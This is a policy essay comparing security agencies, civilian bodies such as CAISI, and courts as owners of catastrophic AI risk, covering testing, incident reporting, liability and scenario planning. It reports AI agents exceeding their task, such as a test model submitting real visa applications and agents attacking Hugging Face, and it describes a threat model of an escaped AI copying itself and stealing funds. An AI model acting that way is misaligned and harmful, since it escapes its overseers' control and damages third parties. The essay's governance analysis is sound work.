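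One argument for giving these risks to security agencies is that companies have little incentive to handle them. Zelikow and colleagues argue that studying what enemies might build is unlikely to be profitable and has nothing to do with any company's business plan. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), a later CNAS report, extends the point to the companies' own products. The leading American developers have published frameworks for handling severe risks, but these are voluntary, and following them costs more as the developers' models become capable of causing harms that were once theoretical. Google agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took three weeks to publish a brief account of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

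Liability gives companies some reason to prevent disasters. The Hoover essay suggests that if public testers found catastrophic risks that far outweighed a product's usefulness, the resulting lawsuits might bankrupt even the biggest firms. But a company can lose only what it is worth, so a $1 trillion company stands to lose about as much from an accident that does $1 trillion of damage as from one that does $10 trillion. Its interests therefore diverge from the public's for accidents on the scale considered here.

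There is much less evidence that regulators share this failing. Airliner crashes are rare, and Egan and colleagues credit a civilian regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, with making flying safer after a period when several agencies and the military shared the job and enforced the rules poorly. Weak private incentives are a reason for public involvement in testing models and setting thresholds, but not for giving that work to the Pentagon. Egan and colleagues fully accept that private incentives are weak, and still recommend that CAISI, the civilian centre, become the lead agency for AI risks across the government. They propose that the National Security Council and the White House science office co-chair a working group on AI and national security.

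### Money for events that may never happen

Unusually, defence ministries can keep getting money for capabilities they may never use. A missile crew that never launches a missile has still done its job, and legislators go on paying for it, whereas a hospital that kept a ward empty for thirty years in case of a plague would have trouble defending its budget. It therefore seems natural to have defence institutions prepare for a danger that may not arrive for decades. This argument applies best to preparing countermeasures and responding to incidents, since both require stocks, staff and exercises that look wasteful in an ordinary year.

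A budget for improbable events does not guarantee a defence against them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles in flight. It received a great deal of money but never produced the impermeable shield it was meant to provide. The armed forces do not regard the planning problem as solved either. *Low-Probability, High-Consequence Events*, a page from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, lists as a research question which risk methods and ways of allocating resources would best prepare special operations forces for such events. One officer's 2025 thesis listed there recommends that the country prepare for radiological disasters by putting resources into emergency preparedness and radiation safety in advance. An open question on a reading list is weak evidence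 that the military cannot plan for such events, but it does not suggest that the military has a settled method that could be applied to AI.

Expertise is a more immediate gap. In December 2024 Zelikow and colleagues wrote that governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure to evaluate the most dangerous uses of AI, though the Energy Department was beginning to build secure computing at its Oak Ridge and Livermore laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) quotes similar complaints from security practitioners in written answers to that year's survey. One described policymakers as dependent on industry voices, with "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another cited a lack of technical expertise among senior officials. These are individuals' remarks about the policymaking community as a whole, so the NSA could still have excellent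 cyber specialists. But the remarks make it harder to argue that responsibility should follow existing competence.

If Congress made a civilian centre responsible for preparing for rare events, it could also fund the centre and protect its budget, just as it funds missile crews. The argument for using security agencies is therefore strongest for capacities that would be wasteful to build twice, such as military logistics or the NSA's cyber operators. Security agencies should carry out the work that needs these capacities, and in some emergencies direct it. For testing and thresholds, the argument rests mostly on which agencies have the money now.

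### What only the government knows

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs help from people with security clearances, who can recognise an answer good enough to be dangerous but cannot simply tell the company what it is. For this reason, according to Egan and colleagues, Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, to assess its models. Zelikow and colleagues expect similar needs elsewhere, because some evaluations and defences may require classified data, police records or government sensor readings, and officials might have to use that material to train a model further.

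Representative Jim Himes's argument in May 2026, when the administration was still fighting over who should evaluate frontier models, also rested on secret knowledge. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He singled out the NSA as "where our real computational brains are". The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can judge better than most what a new hacking tool changes, and it wants to know this before its opponents do.

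Himes was arguing for access. He said that the Commerce Department should also have a role and that people across the government should be examining the models. Access does not depend on ownership. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos, people familiar with the matter told Defense One, but it needed the company's cooperation. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its demands, a dispute that would not have involved a civilian tester. Himes warned that a long dispute could become a massive liability for national security.

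Of the six tasks, estimating the threat benefits most from secret intelligence. The case for security agencies leading this work is very strong for foreign threats, because civilian institutes cannot recruit informants in Chinese laboratories. CNAS considers AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party is pushing development hard, has handled past crises badly and censors information about accidents. If CNAS is right, the first warning of a foreign accident might come from an intercepted message. Most practitioners in the 2026 survey were also concerned about adversaries, with 72 percent ranking hostile misuse of AI among their top three concerns.

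If the risk is loss of control over an American model, the company that built it holds the relevant secrets, such as how it trained the system and what recently went wrong. An intelligence agency's files on Russia will help little. For misuse, the security agencies do hold relevant secrets, but officials can share them with a civilian body. An October 2024 presidential memorandum made the American AI Safety Institute a kind of hub that could do classified work with the security agencies, much as Britain's institute does. Under this arrangement, the agencies play an essential part in testing, but a civilian office runs it.

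### Building the danger in order to defend against it

Vaccine researchers often have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and sometimes have to develop it themselves. Zelikow and colleagues expect AI defence to work the same way. Evaluators would push the most advanced models to do whatever enemies might train or manipulate them to do, which specialists call capability elicitation. Part of the programme would also build models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and colleagues call this a morally challenging necessity. They hope it would produce countermeasures, and also a list of signs that intelligence agencies could use to detect another country doing the same work.

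Few organisations could lawfully and safely train a model to attack water systems, for example. A company that did so would frighten its customers and insurers, and a university could not guard the result. The essay compares the precautions needed to those of the highest-security biological laboratories. It cites RAND researchers, who think the most demanding of their security levels for AI is infeasible "without significant government assistance". Security agencies have guarded sites, vetted staff and long experience of keeping dangerous things secure. The premise therefore gives them a strong claim to lead one part of preparing countermeasures and to run the most hazardous tests.

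The vaccine comparison gives weaker support for putting security agencies in charge, because civilian health agencies also run high-security biological laboratories, and doctors and regulators decide what happens to the vaccines. The comparison also fits some dangers less well than others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers usually have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. Researchers may need years to find a cure for a new disease. Operators of power grids and water plants leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, because the equipment has to keep running or the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. An agency that built an excellent automated hacking tool would soon have a long list of flaws, many of which could not be fixed quickly.

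Research on loss of control can itself create the hazard, because studying a capable AI agent requires running it. Zelikow and colleagues accept that the government would have to regulate the safety of its own evaluation work, as it does with extreme biohazards. The agency that runs the experiments should not also regulate their safety, which is an argument for an outside overseer even in the area where security agencies have their best claim.

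### "Inescapably a matter of national security"

Hendrycks and colleagues make the broadest claim, that superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) is "inescapably a matter of national security". They compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because it would add to a nation's power and could also cause mass destruction. They identify three threats: rival states seeking dominance, terrorists with access to expert help, and AI systems that escape control. Loss of control belongs on the list because its effects would cross borders. A state that builds superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, and if the state loses control of the system, those rivals are still in danger.

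From this they derive a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They also propose keeping AI chips and stolen models away from terrorists, and strengthening their own country's economy and armed forces.

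Much of this work, including spying on foreign data centres and threatening to disable them, clearly belongs to security agencies rather than the Commerce Department, though Commerce does administer export controls on chips. The argument also strengthens the case for giving security agencies part of incident response. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escaped AI system that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to fund its projects, much as North Korean hackers do. If the copies were running in several countries, most of the people with the tools and legal authority to disrupt them abroad would be in military and intelligence agencies.

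This does not mean those agencies should own the development or testing of AI at home. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a government monopoly on building superintelligence. They imagine such a project in a guarded desert compound, visible to satellites, and expect China to respond with threats or sabotage. They recommend looking at AI through a "national security lens", which people in civilian departments can also do.

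The paper also warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate too much risk, accepting a more than ten percent chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Some Americans reasoned similarly during the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat would be worse than the risk of nuclear war. The paper contrasts this with the limit of about three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set when Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

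Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has argued for racing on safety grounds. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries," he said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This is plausible for hostile misuse, since a country with better models can find and repair its weaknesses sooner. But it may be backwards for loss of control, because the country in front is the first to run systems that nobody yet knows how to control. This tension is harder to avoid because Clayton's remit covers broad domestic technology and economic policy as well as threats (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

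Civilian and commercial experts may not resist the same pressure any better. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) blames AI companies and AI safety organisations for promoting risk tolerances "skewed by a purported AI arms race", and argues that these will lower safety standards in military systems. If so, making a different agency responsible for the risk thresholds would achieve little unless that agency also returned to established safety methods.

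The case for security agencies is weakest on the decision to release a model. Zelikow and colleagues write that evaluators should report the risks, that democratic government should weigh them against the benefits, and that the people who assess threats for the defence partnership should not regulate the industry. An intelligence agency may be the first to learn that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but it has no special knowledge of how many patients would die waiting for a drug the same model might have helped discover.

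## The case for a civilian lead, and the case for no special owner

Zelikow and colleagues wanted a defence programme on AI but left civilian institutes in the lead. Others go further and want a civilian body to own most of the work, while security agencies supply intelligence about threats and run the tests that need classified data. A third group doubts that a speculative catastrophe needs a dedicated owner. They would rely on courts, existing agencies and a society that recovers well from shocks.

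### Why civilians

Most frontier AI is a commercial product. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and book flights, and civilian officials normally judge such products in public. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute concerned with civil liberties, told the AP that choosing Jay Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael to run AI policy frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He raises a good objection about whose interests officials will consider, but it does not show that a civilian agency would judge the risk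 of a pandemic better than a security agency would.

Civilian advocates also point out that a company cannot aim for a standard it is not allowed to read. The 2026 executive order takes its threshold from a classified benchmark, whereas NIST publishes its guidance. In 2022 NIST circulated a draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers and users. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) urged NIST to make improbable disasters a central element of the framework. It gave the example of AI that supports decisions in energy, transport and health care, where a cyberattack or malfunction could kill many people. It also explained that insurers and courts may expect companies to follow the framework as part of taking due care, even though it is voluntary. NIST's final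 version, published in January 2023, advises developers to stop work safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage them.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full set of questions for testing an AI model's knowledge of pathogens would be useful to a terrorist. Examination boards publish the syllabus but keep the question paper secret. A civilian body could likewise publish the capabilities that call for extra precautions, while scientists with security clearances keep the test questions.

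Investigating accidents takes different expertise from intelligence work. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and found the real one online when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. There was no adversary whose intentions an analyst could study. An investigator would need to know how the company had trained the model, what tools the model had and what it did at each step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the AP that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way.

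The executive order does little for this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service sees it as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, towards security against external threats. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has people who understand accidents. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But staff can move, and the NSA could hire such people too. The argument for giving the job to the NSA because of its cyber specialists has the same weakness.

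### An incident regime borrowed from reactors, aircraft and laboratories

Civilian agencies already handle some rare disasters, and *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses their rules as a template. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where the worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands within months. A 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the worst reactor accident at 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 indirect deaths from cancer. Ortega did not think AI systems in early 2025 were this dangerous, but he expected that they soon might be.

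His regime would be compulsory and would have three phases.

| Phase | What the company does | What the government agency does | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes a "national security case" before public release; treats any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident | Possibly reviews the case before release | NRC, National Institutes of Health (NIH) and air-safety rules that count near-misses |
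| Rapid response | Reports an incident within 24 hours of discovering it | Coordinates emergency containment where needed | The NRC requires notice within 1 to 24 hours, and the NIH within 24 |
| Hardening defences | Gives investigators access to records and the model; makes the changes they require | Investigates the cause; orders changes at every relevant company | The NRC investigates and makes rules; in aviation two agencies divide the work |

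A national security case is a structured argument that a system does not pose national security risks in public use, with test results supporting each claim. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert to attack critical infrastructure, then discovers that someone is using the model to attack an electricity substation. The claim was false, so the company has an incident to report. Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An engineer on call at night might not be able to judge that. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 have a similar problem. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a near-miss as an event with a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a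 control incident.

Ortega sees that companies could reduce their reporting by claiming very little. He suggests that the agency might review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a claim that broad brings back much of the vagueness he wants to remove. No measurement shows when a chatbot's help has become "meaningful". Reactor operators have an easier job because many of their reporting triggers are physical. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that part of its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, though nothing suggested a meltdown.

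Ortega's regime also begins at public release, but the visa applications and the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, both happened during testing. He says companies could in principle write cases for internal use as well. After the events of 2026, doing so looks essential, at least for loss of control.

Ortega does not name the agency that would receive the reports. The bodies he copies are all civilian, but they divide the work differently. The NRC both investigates accidents and changes the rules, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and leaves the rules to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Separating the two jobs lets investigators criticise the rules without criticising their own agency. An AI version could have CAISI investigate, CISA coordinate the containment of cyberattacks and another office make the rules.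 Military cyber units could still help disable a system running abroad. The regime needs an agency with legal authority and technical staff, and in 2025 the United States did not have one for AI.

### A legal footing for CAISI

CAISI is the obvious candidate for a civilian lead, but it is weak. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June. According to Transformer, its findings had little influence on that decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models.

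By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people think the move might bring it prominence and money, while others worry that findings on cybersecurity or bioweapons could be altered to suit the technology industry. Civilian status hardly makes a centre in this position independent.

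Its budget is also very small. Congress allocated $10 million for the year, about an eighth of the AP's figure for its British counterpart. Transformer says the British budget is almost six times the American one, because it counts half of a $10 million government loan toward CAISI's funding. The companies' published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

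On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the funding insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might attract staff, but it would not require developers to hand over their models.

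In July Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give civilians much more power. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license outside organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power covers part of the decision on release, and it could also reach models still in training, which the June order handles poorly. But an official will struggle to prove that a risk is "imminent" if experts cannot agree whether the model is dangerous at all.

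In September, senators discussed a lighter version that would let the commerce secretary ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. Negotiators also considered a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing. Independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports.

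Cantwell's civilian lead would still depend heavily on people who work on weapons. At a July hearing she said that the national laboratories, with their experts in biodefence and nuclear security, must help the government lead testing (EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes another source of expertise, a research centre that would serve the Commerce Department. The centre would be outside the ordinary civil service and could recruit from the same pool as AI companies.

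Not all supporters of a stronger CAISI want it to stay in the Commerce Department. The department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with holding back a dangerous product. The House bill orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A move to War would give the security agencies the lead.

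Congress had passed none of these proposals by 1 December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would also cover AI systems that help build their successors. But Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, so he might not sign even a popular bill.

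### Checking the NSA's work

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a less ambitious plan that would keep the NSA's authority over covered models and add the outside check the order lacks. The Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would evaluate the evidence, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The government uses a similar procedure, FedRAMP, to approve cloud services for its own use.

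These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would examine, and they already have secure buildings and contracts with the department, which limits the extra cost and delay. But the NSA belongs to the same department, and the centres work with the agencies they would be checking, so they can be fairly independent of Anthropic but not very independent of the NSA. Assessors that report to Congress or a civilian department would be better placed to say that the NSA had set the threshold wrongly.

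The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a powerful model early. The order sets no criteria, so a water company that wants to find flaws in its own systems before attackers get the same model cannot tell whether it would qualify. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA on the criteria. Publishing them looks easy to justify, since they would reveal little that an enemy could use.

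### No dedicated owner

Some people who want no special owner still doubt that AI is safe. Clayton, for example, calls it a national security issue. On 30 September, days before Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, he told CNBC that the country could already address AI harms through consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He rejected a pause in development and compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety.

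In mid-October he said of AI products that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But his task force was also considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He seems to think existing law is enough for now, as long as the government learns of problems quickly. His aviation example supports a stronger conclusion than he draws, because the United States has a dedicated air-safety regulator that can ground aircraft before they crash.

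John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues against regulating AI in advance in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024). Nobody foresaw most of the social effects of the printing press, the steam engine or the car, and he sees no reason to expect today's regulators to do better. Governments mostly dealt with dangerous side effects as they appeared, when people could weigh the actual harms against the benefits. He also expects established companies to influence the rules and use them against newcomers. A regulator set up to prevent an imagined disaster might therefore block useful products and fail to prevent the harms that do occur.

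This argument is strong for jobs, misinformation and most other everyday harms, but it depends on society surviving its first bad experience and learning from it. Car crashes happened one at a time, so safety rules could improve as deaths accumulated. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Cochrane's history gives little guidance on whether AI can cause such an event.

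In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses had to reorganise their work around them. They expect AI to take hold gradually too, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A new model may do well on a test long before hospitals or power companies let it make important decisions. They think this delay gives institutions time to adapt, and that people can keep control of powerful systems with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

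They do not want governments to build policy around one feared scenario. Uncertainty about a catastrophe from superintelligence comes from disagreement over how the world works, and they doubt that a probability can express it usefully. Policies meant to prevent that catastrophe can also make other dangers worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might keep some models from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave much of society dependent on a few similar systems, so a flaw in one could do widespread damage.

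Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means taking steps before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defence in email filters and other systems that a fraudster must get past. They also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. Agencies that already look after computer networks or public health could carry them out, and nobody would need to own "AI catastrophe".

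The Hugging Face attack tests this view. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 autonomous actions against Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. No hospital or power company had to adopt the technology first, so slow adoption offered no protection. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and ordinary defences of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helped to keep the consequences small. The main disagreement is over whether such defences would work against a much more capable system.

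Resilience also needs funding, since a general preference for it does not give the operators of power grids and water plants the money or staff to repair old flaws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the parts of Cantwell's plan in which federal agencies would help local governments strengthen their systems. It also supports her use of NIST, because NIST's standards are flexible and usually voluntary. But Cantwell wants auditors to verify compliance before release, which would make the standards much less voluntary than Cato hopes.

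### What liability can and cannot pay for

Liability is appealing largely because courts can act without a new agency. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* describes a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, to hold developers of some dangerous AI systems strictly liable. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the company was careless, but under strict liability the company pays for foreseeable harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Firms that blast rock with explosives are already held to this standard. The rule would cover a system that created a large and foreseeable risk despite reasonable care, but not a chess program.

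Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with Clayton that the law already applies. In *Slippery slop*, she lists product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and notes that several judges have let early cases against AI companies proceed. She also wants prosecutors to pursue executives personally. That could matter a great deal, since the threat of prison does not depend on how much a company is worth. But Khan also asks Congress for mandatory testing and independent supervision.

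Because a company can lose only what it is worth, liability gives it too little financial reason to prevent losses far larger than that. If releasing a model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and courts valued each life at $10 million, the potential loss would be $100 trillion and the expected loss $100 billion. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much would have an expected liability of only $2 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend $10 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $100 billion to society.

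Insurance, bonds and compensation funds increase the money available for victims, but not to $100 trillion. Common Dreams objects more fundamentally that all these tools assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Money cannot compensate the dead, and after a large enough disaster there may be no working court to award it. The article concludes that the harm has to be prevented through licensing, independent tests and a legal power to stop deployment.

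Weil answers part of this by suggesting that a court could impose extra damages after a smaller accident, to charge the company for the catastrophe it had risked. In the example above, liability leaves $98 billion of expected loss uncovered. If one such release in ten caused a smaller accident that victims could sue over, the court would have to add $980 billion in each of those cases, which a $2 trillion company could just about pay.

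The calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were one in 10,000, the extra damages would be $98 billion, and if it were one in 100, they would be $9.8 trillion, almost five times what the company is worth. A jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes first. Liability is well suited to the visa applications and perhaps to the Hugging Face attack, where victims and damage are easy to identify. For risks of mass death, it is useful alongside public testing but would be a poor substitute for it.

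The administration has combined existing law with self-regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility (Bloomberg, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). The companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The accord creates private owners for some tasks, but the public cannot vote them out and no court can enforce the promises they made under it.

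### Mixed designs

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks the government could do better without creating an agency or passing a law. Writing in the Oman Observer, she proposes a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the frontier companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near-misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind them might be. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the scenarios, the evidence for and against them, and steps to reduce the risks.

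The assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president. Easterly compares her idea with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme through which rival companies shared information about threats. Unlike that programme, her council would have a weekly schedule and an official who had to act on its findings.

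That official would still need other legal powers to take a model from an unwilling company or delay its release. The council's members would mostly be people who build AI or study threats, with no obvious place for anyone to speak for patients or small businesses when a precaution was expensive. A council that met every week to consider worst cases might also find it hard to report that little had happened.

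The American AI Security Act would put more of the power in statute. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced it on 10 November. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A company could generally deploy a model only after adopting the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

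This is close to the reverse of the British arrangement, since a civilian department would make the rules while an intelligence agency tested the models and heavily influenced their release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The reviews would cover cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control. The listed threats draw more on the NSA's access to secrets than on its knowledge of accidents. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could reach the market if the NSA has too few staff to finish its review in time.

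Another mix of civilian and defence roles is already taking shape. According to Hoefer, in October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, the War Department's research chief, in charge of designing the reporting process. NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their voluntary practices the next day. A defence official is therefore designing how companies report incidents involving products with mostly civilian uses, while a civilian centre helps to define what counts as an incident.

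### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in this debate wants the government to learn more about frontier models. They disagree partly about how well anyone can plan for an event whose odds can't be reliably estimated. If military planners have learned to do this, and that skill applies to AI, the case for giving them the lead is much stronger. Advocates of a civilian lead see comparable skill in reactor and air-safety agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that detailed planning for a single scenario is worth much, whoever does it.

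They also disagree about which precedent fits AI. Someone who compares AI to a nuclear reactor will want an independent regulator, while someone who compares it to the atomic bomb will look to defence agencies. Cochrane compares it to the car, which governments regulated as they discovered its dangers.

It is harder to decide by analogy whether secrecy is useful. Secrecy protects the sources of intelligence about a foreign weapons programme, but when an American company makes a mistake in training its own model, secrecy may mainly stop outside experts from finding the mistake.

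Every candidate has another job that could conflict with managing these risks. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and can use the hacking skills it would be testing for, the Commerce Department promotes American business, and AI companies have products to sell. Which owner a person prefers will depend a good deal on which of these conflicts they think Congress, the courts and the public could keep in check.

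## How security planners prepare for events without reliable odds

Defence planners had to make decisions without reliable odds long before officials worried about AI. A warship ordered this year, for example, may serve for thirty years, possibly in a war that nobody now expects. Researchers at RAND developed many of the methods for making such decisions. In his 2012 review for RAND, Paul Davis lists seven broad ways to deal with uncertainty. Planners can wait until they know more, pay for information, prepare for a threat worse than the one they expect, or buy flexibility as insurance. They can also try to anticipate particular problems, build an organisation that copes well with surprises, or act early to make trouble less likely, for instance by forming alliances.

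Philip Zelikow's call for the government to evaluate dangerous AI before deciding on limits is mainly a proposal to gather information. Planning methods help officials decide which preparations to make and how much of each. No method supplies reliable odds, so officials either estimate the odds anyway or try to choose without them, depending on the method.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planners begin with a decision, such as whether to build a new kind of ship, and list the political, economic and technical changes that could affect it. They combine these changes into a few stories about the future that differ in important ways, then work out how the decision would turn out in each. They also list early signs to watch for that would suggest which story is coming true.

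Davis traces the method to Herman Kahn's work at RAND in the 1950s. In a later version, the Day After exercise, participants act as decision-makers at three points in time. They face a looming crisis, then deal with it after it has gone badly wrong, and then return to the present to choose measures that would prevent it or limit the damage. RAND has run these exercises on cyberwar and nuclear proliferation, sometimes with senior officials. An exercise can make an improbable event feel real and produce a useful list of measures, but participants learn nothing about how likely the event is.

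Planning without reliable odds depends heavily on which scenarios planners choose. From the 1960s the Pentagon judged most of its investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, criticises this habit in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a study for CNAS. He explains that officials assumed that forces able to fight such a demanding war could handle anything smaller. But the M-1 tank, excellent against other tanks in central Germany, was too heavy for most bridges in the developing world and burned a great deal of fuel in places with poor supply lines. Preparing for the hardest case did not prepare the military for all the others. A government that prepared only for the worst imaginable cyberattack would likewise find few of its preparations useful in a pandemic.

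Adding more scenarios helps, but RAND researchers whom Danzig quotes call any small selection "ultimately arbitrary". Davis proposes searching widely first, then picking a few cases that are difficult in different ways. One study of long-range conventional strikes ended with tests of how quickly forces could respond, how well they could find moving targets, and whether they could destroy deeply buried buildings. A weapon that passes every test will probably cope with whatever situation arises, but only if the search found all the important kinds of difficulty, and planners have no rule for judging when they have searched enough.

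### The reasonable worst case

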